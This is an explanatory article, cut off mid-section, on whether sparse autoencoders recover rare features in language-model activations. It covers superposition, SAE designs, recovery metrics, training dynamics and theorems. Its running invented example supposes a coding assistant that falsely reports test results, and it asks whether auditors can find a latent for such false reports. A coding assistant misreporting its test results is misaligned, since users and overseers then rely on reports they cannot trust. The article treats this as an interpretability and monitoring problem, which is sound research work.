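# Whether sparse autoencoders recover rare features

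## What does it mean to recover a feature, and when is a feature rare?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of the model produces for one token (a word or piece of a word). The individual numbers, the layer's neurons, often mean little by themselves. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each vector stands for one thing a person can name.

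Bricken and colleagues listed several uses for the dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, including monitoring a network for one specific feature. The features most worth monitoring may be active very rarely, so it matters whether SAEs find those too. The answer depends on what counts as finding a feature and on which dataset is used to measure how rare it is.

### Features as directions

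The theory behind SAEs treats an activation $x$ as a sparse weighted sum:

$$x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i f_i$$

The vectors $f_1, \dots, f_N$ are the feature directions, each of length one. The number $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, and it is zero for nearly all features on any given input. The constant $b$ is an offset. A feature is a property that the model represents as a direction in its activations, and it fires on an input when its $a_i$ is above zero. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), mostly at Anthropic, described features this way in *Toy Models of Superposition* and stressed that this is a claim about networks that could be false. They also acknowledged that they had no satisfactory definition of a feature. The definition they used was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they conceded is slightly circular.

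In the equation, $N$ can exceed the number of dimensions, in which case the features are in superposition. A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $D$. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature fires, every direction that overlaps with it looks slightly active too.

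Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were on all the time, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature firing at strength 1 registers as about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour. Storing more features is worth this interference only because sparse features seldom fire together.

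*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes recent findings of interpretable features with more complicated geometry than a single direction. For those features, a poor recovery score may result as much from wrongly assuming that each one is a single direction as from a bad SAE.

The features and numbers in this example are invented. A coding assistant edits a program, runs the tests and tells the user the results. Its activations contain one direction for "test results are being reported" (the reporting feature) and another for "the reported results are false" (the false-report feature). The false-report feature fires only when the reporting feature does, because there must be a report for it to be false. In a million tokens of the assistant's work, the reporting feature is active on 10,000 tokens, and the false-report feature is active on 100 of those. An auditor would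 very much want a latent for the false-report feature.

### What an SAE computes

An SAE has to work back from $x$ to the strengths $a_i$ when nobody knows the directions. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation into a vector $z$ with one entry per latent, a latent being one hidden unit of the SAE. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The decoder then builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ by adding up, for each active latent $j$, its activation $z_j$ times its decoder direction $w_j$, which is column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. If all goes well, each $w_j$ lands on some true $f_i$, and $z_j$ is above zero exactly when $a_i$ is. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower the average of a loss, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso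 (2026) write in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial activations with known features, as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}(z) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term of the training loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activations spread over many latents, and the optional third helps to keep latents in use. No term depends directly on the true features, so recovering them is only a hoped-for result of reconstructing well with few latents.

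SAE designs differ mainly in how they get sparsity:

- An L1 SAE uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and adds the sum of the latent activations to the loss. That sum falls when activations get smaller as well as when fewer latents fire, so the SAE underestimates strengths.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest encoder values on each input and zeroes the rest. It needs no penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that one input can use more latents than another. After training, a fixed threshold takes over from the ranking.
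- A JumpReLU SAE has a learned threshold for each latent, zeroes anything below it and leaves anything above it unchanged. Its penalty is the count of active latents. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), who proposed it in *Jumping Ahead*, chose that count to avoid the shrinkage that L1 causes.
- A Matryoshka SAE borrows one of these rules and changes the rest of the loss. It adds up the losses of nested dictionaries, for instance the first 2,048 latents, the first 8,192 and all 32,768, each of which must reconstruct the activation alone. That pushes common, general concepts into the early latents.

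Four numbers summarise a trained SAE. Its width is the number of latents, and its L0 is the average number active on one input. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. The fourth is the number of dead latents, which never fire on the evaluation data. During training, Bricken and colleagues checked for latents that had stopped firing and reset those latents' encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

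### Two kinds of recovery

Suppose that somebody does know the true features, because they generated the data. One test is then geometric. For a true direction $f_i$, direction recovery asks for the highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction:

$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot w_j}{\|f_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and count features that score above 0.8. This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees and leaves 36% of the latent's squared length perpendicular to the feature. If the two directions in the coding example are perpendicular, a latent made of 0.8 of the false-report direction and 0.6 of the reporting direction scores exactly 0.8 against the false-report direction.

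The maximum lets one latent serve as the best match for several features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) rules that out by pairing latents and features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averaging over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |w_j \cdot f_i|$$

$L$ is the width, $N$ is the number of true features, and all the vectors have length one. Because of the denominator, the leftover features drop out of the average when the SAE has fewer latents than there are features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built an ideal 4,096-latent SAE for data with 16,384 features by copying in the 4,096 directions that fire most often. It has an MCC of exactly 1, although the rarest three quarters of the features have no latent. A high MCC from a narrow SAE therefore doesn't show whether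 it recovered the rare tail, the features with the lowest firing rates. An average of maximum cosine similarity over every true feature would include the features that MCC leaves out.

Papers also use the name MCC for different measures. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) computes MCC from Pearson correlations and scores the dictionary and the latent activations separately. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses MCC for the correlation between matched latents' activations in two different SAEs. From here on, MCC refers to the cosine version.

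Detection is the other kind of recovery: does the latent fire when the feature does? Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really present. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. Detection F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 depends on how rare the feature is. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of a feature's occurrences and, by mistake, on 1% of all other tokens. If the feature is present on one token in ten, precision is 0.91 and F1 is 0.90. If it is present on one token in a thousand, the same error rates give about eleven mistaken firings for every correct one, so precision falls to 0.08 and F1 to 0.15. A latent for a rare feature therefore has to be far more selective to reach the same F1. Some latents are. In the training text of Bricken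 and colleagues, Arabic script accounted for 0.13% of tokens but for 81% of the tokens on which one latent fired, and for 98% where that latent fired strongly. Its recall was less consistent, as it did not fire on several instances of the Arabic definite article, where a different latent did.

Direction recovery and detection can disagree because cosine similarity depends only on the decoder, while F1 depends only on when the latents fire. Chanin trained SAEs of five designs at a range of L0 values on the *SynthSAEBench* data. As L0 rose, F1 fell steadily for four of the designs, while MCC held level or rose gently. Firing too often lowers the precision of a latent that points in the right direction, but doesn't affect its cosine similarity. A latent can also fire on exactly the right tokens but add the wrong vector. Chanin created an extreme case by shuffling the decoder directions of an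 SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's open language models, so that every latent fired as before but contributed another latent's direction. A standard test that predicts labelled concepts from a handful of latents scored 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after it, and the automatic test of whether latents have describable meanings stayed at 0.790. Scores collapsed only on the tests that use the SAE to intervene on the model.

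Nobody can compute either measure directly on a real language model, because both require a list of the true directions, and no such list exists. F1 also requires knowing when each feature is on. The Arabic check was possible because the script occupies known blocks of Unicode characters. Bricken and colleagues admitted that most of their latents, such as one for text about fantasy games, would be much harder to check this way. Even with good labels, the check compares a latent with a human concept, which may not match the model's own features.

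When the true features are unknown, a common fallback is to compare SAEs with each other. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes training twice from different random starting points and using MCC to match the results. *Beyond SAEs* does this with decoder directions. Agreement shows that a latent is stable, but it can't reveal a rare feature that both runs missed.

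### Rare in which data?

The firing rate of a feature or latent is the fraction of inputs, usually tokens, on which it is active. The rate is defined only for a specified set of inputs, and what counts as a low rate varies even between synthetic tests. The features in *SynthSAEBench* have nominal firing rates from 40% down to one in 2,000. In the version of their test with unequal rates, Korznikov and colleagues drew rates between about one in 16 and about one in 316,000. The lowest rate in that range is about 160 times lower than the lowest in *SynthSAEBench*, so "rare features" refers to different populations in the two tests.

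Low firing rates also make recovery harder to measure. Chanin evaluated on pools of 60,000 activations. A feature that fires once in 2,000 inputs appears about 30 times in such a pool, so a recall estimate of 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. A perfect latent for a feature that fires once in 316,000 inputs has about an 83% chance of never firing on the pool, in which case it would look dead in a simple count of activations.

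For a real model there are three sets of data in which a feature can be rare.

The SAE's own training data shapes the dictionary most directly. Researchers usually pick a large public text collection. Chanin used The Pile for Gemma 2 2B, and Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens of OpenWebText for the same model. If a coding assistant's false test reports turned up in such text once in 100 million tokens (again an invented figure), 500 million tokens would contain five examples. In principle, this kind of rarity is easy to fix by collecting activations from the assistant at work and training on those.

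Rarity in the model's training data is harder to fix, because the model may have learned no direction for a distinction that almost never helped it predict its training text. In the small model of Bricken and colleagues, the first two kinds of rarity roughly coincide, since the language model and the SAE learned from the same collection. They differ when someone trains an SAE on web text for a model that also trained at length on programming tasks.

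A feature can also be rare in deployment, that is, among the inputs the model receives in use. Its frequency there determines how much traffic an auditor must search to see it fire once. In the invented numbers above, the false-report feature is active on one token in 10,000 overall, but on one in 100 of the tokens where test results are being reported. An auditor who looks only at test reports will therefore see it far more often than one who samples at random. Even in those reports, it still occurs alongside a harmless feature that fires a hundred times as often.

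### Four ways to miss it

An auditor who searches the dictionary for a false-report latent and finds none could be in any of four situations, each needing a different remedy.

The model may not represent the feature. Three of the five features in the toy network above had no direction when features were dense, so no SAE could have found them there. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the same outcome in a toy model where every feature is equally important. Depending on the data and the number of dimensions, the best solution can give some features vectors of length zero. A coding assistant could likewise write false reports out of carelessness and have nothing inside it that separates them from true ones, in which case a wider SAE would not help.

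A model may also represent a feature that has no corresponding latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with fewer latents than features because, they argue, SAEs for language models are always narrower than the true feature set. The size of that set is unknown, so this is an assumption, though a plausible one for large models. If it holds, some features will not have their own latent, and training determines which.

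A latent may also carry the feature mixed with something else. When the SAE has too few latents, one may blend correlated features, which researchers call hedging. In absorption, the latent for a specific feature takes on the direction of a general feature, whose own latent then does not fire when the specific feature is present. Both can affect the false-report feature, because it never fires without the reporting feature.

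Finally, a clean latent may exist without anyone knowing it is there. The automatic labelling test that Chanin audited picks 1,000 latents at random by default and has a language model describe what each one fires on. In an SAE with about 65,000 latents, any particular latent has roughly a 1.5% chance of being picked. Even if the test labelled every latent, it could still mislabel one that fires on false reports of test results. The texts that activate this latent most strongly would all be reports of test results, and a labeller without the test logs couldn't tell that they were false, so it would reasonably label the latent "reports of test results".

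## Why does training favour common features?

When an SAE has no latent for a feature that the model represents, the cause is the SAE's training, which determines its decoder directions. Training can miss a feature just because it is rare. To separate the effect of rarity from that of correlation, suppose that features fire independently and that their directions are perpendicular, or nearly so.

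### What a missing feature costs

Take a feature with direction $f$ that fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs, always with strength $m$. If no latent represents it, then on every input where it fires the reconstruction falls short by the vector $m f$, which has squared length $m^2$. On all other inputs nothing is missing. Compared with an SAE that has a perfect latent for this feature, the average reconstruction error is higher by

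$$\Delta = p\,m^2$$

If the strength varies, $m^2$ is the average squared strength on the inputs where the feature fires. The decoder's bias can absorb the feature's average contribution, so the exact figure is $p(1-p)m^2$, but the difference is negligible for a rare feature.

If features have perpendicular directions, the squared errors from missing several of them add up. Another latent can slightly reduce the error from a missing feature $f$ if its direction is only nearly perpendicular to $f$. A latent whose direction has a cosine of 0.1 with $f$ can remove at most 1% of that squared error.

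*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) derives almost the same weight. It approximates the reconstruction loss by a sum over features, weighting each feature by the probability that it fires *alone* times its average squared strength. This approximation requires extreme sparsity. For $n$ features, the theorem allows firing rates up to $1/n$, but at that rate the error bound is as large as the worst loss on any input, so the bound is informative only when features are much rarer than that. In a language model, many features are active on each token, and hardly any fires alone. The simpler formula $p\,m^2$ doesn't require features to fire alone, but it does require their directions to be close to perpendicular.

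An SAE with too few latents reconstructs best by keeping the features with the largest $p\,m^2$, where $p$ is how often a feature fires and $m$ is its strength when it does, regardless of how much an auditor wants to find them. A feature with $p = 0.00001$ must have $m = 100$ to match one with $p = 0.1$ and $m = 1$. In the coding example, the false-report feature fires on one token in 10,000 and the reporting feature on one in 100. At equal strength, the false-report feature's product is a hundredth of the reporting feature's, so it would need to be ten times as strong to match it.

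### Why a sparsity penalty does not exclude rare features

One might expect the sparsity penalty to make matters worse, as if a latent that is rarely useful were not worth its cost. But the SAE pays the penalty only on inputs where the latent fires. Under an L0 penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, a dedicated latent lowers the total loss by

$$p\,(m^2 - \lambda)$$

Under an L1 penalty, the best activation is $m - \lambda/2$, slightly below the true strength, and the latent lowers the loss by

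$$p\,\big(m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)^2 \quad \text{if } m > \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

In both cases $p$ multiplies the whole gain, so it cannot change the gain's sign. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a version for features of strength 1, with a gain of $p(1-\lambda)$ per latent. A penalty can therefore make it worthwhile to leave out a feature because it is weak, but not because it is rare. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, and which latents it keeps on an input depends on their encoder values for that input, not on how often they fire on other inputs.

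When feature directions overlap in superposition, a latent also picks up interference from other features and sometimes fires when its own feature is absent. The loss added by these mistakes does not shrink with $p$. If a latent for a feature with $p = 0.00001$ fires wrongly on one input in 10,000, it makes ten mistakes for every correct firing, and it raises the loss unless the mistaken activations are much weaker than the correct ones. Raising the threshold removes most of the mistakes, but the latent then also misses the feature's weaker occurrences. The latent can still lower the loss, but by less than the formula suggests.

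With enough latents, data and training time, the ideal SAE for this kind of data would include a latent for a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens. Actual SAEs can miss such a feature because they have too few latents, learn rare directions too slowly, or train on too few examples.

### Too few latents

Michaud and colleagues turn the shortage of latents into an allocation problem. Suppose that feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$ and that the SAE assigns $n_i$ latents to it, which leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when the feature fires. Training then amounts to minimising

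$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $N$ is the width. If every feature is a single direction of equal strength, one latent is enough for each, and the best allocation gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features. Making the SAE wider adds features in order of frequency. The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that directions are perpendicular. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and overlapping directions violate these assumptions.

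In the same model, good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the rare features. Suppose there are infinitely many features, all equally strong, and the firing rate of the $i$-th most common one is proportional to $i^{-1.5}$. An SAE with 10,000 latents then misses infinitely many features, but together they account for less than 1% of the summed $p\,m^2$. Making the SAE four times as wide adds 30,000 features to the dictionary but barely changes explained variance, because it only halves that small remainder.

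An SAE with more latents than there are features may still miss rare features if some common features can use up many latents each. A feature manifold is a property that takes up several dimensions and varies continuously, such as a position on a circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle, extra latents kept lowering the loss slightly, each covering a shorter arc, until there were dozens of them. Latents used to divide a common circle more finely are not available for rare features. The problem becomes serious if, as the SAE gets wider, the loss on the manifold falls more slowly than the loss from unlearned rare features, because most of the new latents then go to the manifold. In one simulation, where the most frequent feature was such a manifold and all the others were single directions, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3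 million features.

It isn't clear that SAEs trained on real models divide up manifolds. When Michaud and colleagues let the points on a manifold vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs did not divide it up, and the loss levelled off early. They leave the question open because nobody knows the shapes of real manifolds or the true distribution of firing rates.

### Slow learning of rare directions

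An SAE learns by gradient descent: at each step, the training program computes how the loss changes with each parameter (the gradient) and moves the parameters a little way downhill. Suppose that a latent already fires on exactly the right inputs, with activation 1, and that only its decoder direction $w$ is still wrong. If the loss is half the squared error and the SAE reconstructs everything else correctly, the average gradient is

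$$p\,(w - f)$$

The factor $p$ appears because inputs without the feature contribute nothing. With step size $\eta$, the error shrinks by a fraction $\eta p$ per step. Halving the error takes 10,000 times as many steps at $p = 0.00001$ as at $p = 0.1$.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, prove a version for a whole dictionary of $K$ latents, each either on or off. Let $W$ be the decoder and $W^*$ the best decoder for one minibatch, the small set of inputs behind a single update. Let $E$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average of $z_i z_j$ over that minibatch, so that its diagonal holds the firing rates $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_K$. Ordinary gradient descent in very small steps then follows

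$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\eta\,(W - W^*)\,E$$

Different combinations of latents improve at different speeds, which depend on the eigenvalues of $E$. To achieve the same fractional reduction in error, the slowest combination takes at least $\rho_{\max}/\rho_{\min}$ times as long as the fastest. If the rates are Zipfian, with $\rho_i$ proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, that ratio is $K^\alpha$ for $K$ latents. With 16,384 latents and $\alpha = 0.5$, the slowest combination takes at least 128 times as long.

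Other rate distributions give larger gaps. Nominal rates in *SynthSAEBench* span a factor of 800, and rates in the test by Korznikov and colleagues span a factor of nearly 20,000.

The second half of the theorem concerns the natural gradient, a correction that rescales each update by how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities the model assigns to data. Under the theorem's conditions, this rescaling cancels $E$, so rare and common directions improve at the same rate. Vafaii and colleagues use this correction in their training method, BeFOND.

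The theorem has restrictive assumptions. It considers one minibatch at a time, assumes Gaussian noise with unit variance in every dimension, and holds the inferred activations and the model's prior expectations about them fixed while the decoder changes. The exact cancellation also requires the average products of activations under the prior to match the inferred ones. For real SAEs, the most important of these assumptions is that the activations are fixed, because the encoder and decoder learn together. A latent that doesn't yet fire on the right inputs also receives gradients from the wrong ones. The theorem therefore describes only how the decoder settles once a latent fires on roughly the right inputs.

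Many SAEs train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. This helps rare features but doesn't fully compensate for their rarity. Near the best decoder, the average gradient along a rare direction is proportional to $p$, while the typical size of the noisy gradient is proportional to $\sqrt{p}$, so the average update is still proportional to $\sqrt{p}$. The condition number, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature, measures how far the slowest direction lags. Vafaii and colleagues show that it is still at least $K^{\alpha/2}$ for independent features with known activations, when Adam's estimates are frozen at their expected values at the optimum. In the example, this bound is about 11 instead of 128. Adam also adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is large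 compared with the gradient noise, the gap widens again towards the full ratio.

Longer training could probably make up for a lag of 11. For the wider range of rates that Korznikov and colleagues used, the same bound gives a lag of about 140, and it is much less obvious that a normal training run is long enough for that.

### Too few examples

Vafaii and colleagues trained on 200 million samples in their synthetic tests with as many latents as features. A feature that fires once in 316,000 inputs would fire about 630 times in that many samples. The table gives the expected counts for other rates, and its last row uses the invented rate for false test reports in web text.

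| Firing rate | Expected firings in 200 million samples | Average gap between firings, in batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20,000,000 | less than one |
| 1 in 2,000 | 100,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 98 |
| 1 in 316,000 | 630 | 309 |
| 1 in 100 million | 2 | 98,000 |

Whether 630 examples are enough depends on how much else each activation contains. Suppose that someone marked all the inputs on which the feature fires, subtracted the overall mean and averaged those activations. The feature would contribute the same vector every time, while the contributions of the other features would partly cancel. If thirty other features of equal strength are active on each input, the average over $n$ examples has a cosine with the true direction of about

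$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 30/n}}$$

The cosine is 0.98 for $n = 630$ and 0.38 for $n = 5$, and about 53 examples are enough to reach the 0.8 threshold of Korznikov and colleagues. So 630 examples contain enough information to find the direction, at least when features are independent. But the SAE's inputs are unlabelled, so training has to find which 630 of the 200 million belong together. With 630 examples, slow learning is probably the more serious obstacle, whereas with five the lack of data is decisive. Going through the same activations several times adds training steps but no new examples, so it can help with slow learning but not with a lack of data.

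### Latents that never fire

Dead latents make a shortage of latents worse. If 70% of an SAE's 32,000 latents are dead, it can represent at most 9,600 features, and the features left out are those with the smallest $p\,m^2$. An SAE with as many latents as there are features can still run short. In the synthetic tests of Vafaii and colleagues, standard JumpReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents for 16,384 features ended training with about half of their latents dead.

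A latent that outputs zero on every input gets no gradient on its encoder weights, because small changes to those weights leave the output at zero. It therefore can't recover by itself. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two ways a latent can end up always outputting zero. Its encoder value may be negative on every input, so the ReLU always sets it to zero, or, in a TopK SAE, the value may be positive but never among the $k$ largest.

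Both can happen before training starts. Suppose that one dimension of the activations is always near 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. An initial encoder weight of 0.01 on that dimension adds 10 to the latent's value on every input, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10. The first latent fires on everything and the second on nothing, whatever the input contains. Simon and colleagues measure the severity of this offset by $\gamma$, the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For 100,000 evaluation samples, they derive that the share of latents with permanently negative values at the start is

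$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The share is about one in 100,000 at $\gamma = 1$, about 30% at $\gamma = 8$, and close to half for very large $\gamma$. Competition for the top $k$ places can push the total far higher, up to 99.2% for an SAE with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$.

This cause of dead latents is unrelated to how rare any feature is, and it seems to matter less for language models than for other models. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model in their collection, but the same configuration left 72% of latents dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

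In synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$, dead latents that had lost the competition revived within about 200,000 steps, as the active latents' values fell. Latents with permanently negative values could revive only after the SAE's bias had learned the mean activation. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of all latents were still dead after two million steps. AuxK, an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss, gives no gradient to a latent whose value is negative. It mainly stops more latents from falling below zero. Initialising the bias at the centre of the activations removes the offset, and on the protein model ESM3 this cut the initial share of dead latents from 83% to almost zero.

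Latents can still die when the data is centred. In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so latents that point in other directions lose the competition to activate, and about 58% of latents were still dead after training. Large learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can also kill latents that were working at the start.

Tang and colleagues add an explanation based on the shape of the loss. Their smallest example has two perpendicular features with equal weight and two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. Latent 1 fires for both features, and its decoder direction lies halfway between them. Latent 2 is dead. The loss is 1, although it would be 0 if each feature had its own latent. Yet the gradient is zero for both the encoder and the decoder, so training can stop there. They prove that such partial minima are widespread, but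 they don't show how often training ends in one.

Unequal weights make the example more relevant to rare features. Suppose that feature 1 has ten times the $p\,m^2$ of feature 2. The halfway position is then no longer stationary, and gradient descent turns latent 1 towards feature 1 until it no longer represents feature 2 at all. Latent 2 could represent feature 2, but it gets no gradient. The SAE ends up with a clean latent for the common feature and none for the rare one, despite having enough latents for both.

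Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used to reset dead latents, can get an SAE out of this position, but it can also destroy a working latent if the feature is rare enough. Vafaii and colleagues trained some comparison SAEs with batches of 1,024 and treated a latent as dead if it didn't fire for 100 updates in one design, or 1,000 in another. Both limits are safe for the feature rates in *SynthSAEBench*. But a perfect latent for a feature that fires once in 316,000 inputs has about a 72% chance of not firing for 100 updates, and about a 4% chance for 1,000. With the shorter limit, resampling would keep resetting that latent.

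## When does sparsity make recovery easier?

Several theorems guarantee recovery when features are sparse overall, meaning that few are active on any one input. This sparsity reduces interference between features. It is different from relative rarity, which means that a feature fires much less often than the others in the same data. SAEs tend to miss relatively rare features because their rarity reduces their share of the loss.

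The synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues has 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, and about 20 are active on each input. If all features fire equally often, each fires on one input in 160. If every active feature has strength 1, the 20 active features produce interference of typical size $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$ along any other feature's direction. A latent that points exactly along its feature and has a firing threshold of 0.5 would fire by mistake on about 13% of inputs.

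If every feature were ten times rarer, only two would be active on a typical input, the interference would fall to 0.14, and mistaken firings would fall to about 0.02%. Each feature would still account for 1/3,200 of the loss.

If only one feature becomes 1,000 times rarer, its share of the loss falls by a factor of about 1,000, but the interference along its direction stays at 0.45 because that interference comes from the other features. The feature therefore becomes harder to recover. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all the features in the version with equal firing rates.

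### What the classical theorems guarantee

SAEs are one way of doing dictionary learning, which people studied in signal processing long before they applied it to language models. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out when a dataset has only one sparse explanation. Their data has the form $y = Aa$, where the columns of $A$ are $m$ feature directions and at most $k$ entries of $a$ are nonzero. They assume the spark condition:

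$$A a_1 = A a_2 \;\Rightarrow\; a_1 = a_2 \quad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } a_1, a_2$$

Recovery requires that two different combinations of at most $k$ features never produce the same activation. This can hold even in superposition, where there are more features than dimensions. Random feature directions almost always meet this condition if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times $k \log(m/k)$, where $m$ is the number of features.

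The proof is easy for $k = 1$. Take $m$ inputs, one for each feature. Any dictionary that reconstructs each input with a single latent must have a latent along each feature's direction. Two features cannot share a latent, because the spark condition rules out parallel directions. So the dictionary matches the true one, up to the order and scale of its columns. This argument needs only one example of each feature, regardless of how often the feature fires.

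For larger $k$, Hillar and Sommer show that $k+1$ random examples of every possible set of $k$ active features are enough for recovery. That makes 646,800 inputs for 100 features and $k = 3$, and about $10^{53}$ for 3,200 features and $k = 20$. Far fewer may be enough, but the proof uses this much variety.

The guarantee holds for any algorithm that reconstructs the data exactly with at most $k$ latents per input. An SAE that leaves even a small reconstruction error may have left out the rare features. An SAE that can use more latents than there are active features may learn the wrong directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which all the data lies along one direction and the SAE can use two latents at once. Two latents tilted equally to either side of that direction can reconstruct the data perfectly at infinitely many angles, because their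 sideways parts cancel.

Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, needed far less data for a weaker guarantee. They considered dictionaries that reproduce the data exactly and looked for the one with the smallest sum of absolute strengths, which is an L1 criterion. In their model, features fire independently with the same probability $\rho$, strengths are Gaussian, and there are as many features as dimensions. If the directions do not overlap too much, the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum once the number of inputs reaches

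$$N \ge C K \log K$$

where $K$ is the number of features and $C$ depends on $\rho$. A local minimum is a place where training would stay if it started close enough. The theorem doesn't show that training gets there from a random start.

In simulations with two features, Gribonval and Schnass found that errors were very rare when the cosine between the directions was below $1 - \rho$, at least for small $\rho$ and plenty of data. At $\rho = 0.1$, the cosine could be almost 0.9. Features can therefore overlap more when the data is sparser, but recovering them takes more inputs. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) gives the number of inputs needed as $K \log K / \rho$, up to a constant, and extends the analysis to dictionaries with more features than dimensions. Halving every firing rate doubles the number of inputs needed, so each feature must still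 fire the same number of times. Every feature in this model has the same $\rho$, so the model doesn't cover features that are rarer than others.

Relative rarity does appear in a theorem by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, who consider dictionaries with fewer latents than features. Order the $M$ features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the firing rate of the $i$-th. A dictionary with $m$ latents and close to the lowest possible loss is sure to recover feature $i$ if

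$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

The sum is the combined firing rate of all the features beyond the first $m$. Dividing every rate by ten divides both sides by ten, so only the relative rates matter.

If rates are again proportional to $i^{-1.5}$ and the SAE has 10,000 latents, the guarantee covers only the 13 most common features, even with $C = 1$. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction in simulations and think the bound is too pessimistic. If the dictionary has room for every feature, the sum is zero and the theorem covers all of them, however rare. The lowest possible loss is then also zero, so "close to the lowest" means exact reconstruction, as in the theorem of Hillar and Sommer.

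Peng and colleagues also tested a consequence of the theorem on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE up to 131,072 latents. More common features were more likely to persist. This fits the theorem, although stable directions need not be the model's true features.

### Features that shrink or vanish

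Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study what an SAE does with features that interfere. Their features fire independently, each with the same probability $1 - S$, where $S$ is the sparsity. Their SAE has no biases and no sparsity penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. If $W$ is the matrix of true feature directions, their closed-form solution uses $W^\top$ as the encoder. The recovered strengths are then

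$$\hat{a} = \sigma(W^\top W a)$$

The diagonal entries of $W^\top W$ are 1, and the off-diagonal entries are the overlaps between features. Cui and colleagues assume these overlaps are zero or negative, as in the opposed pairs that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy network.

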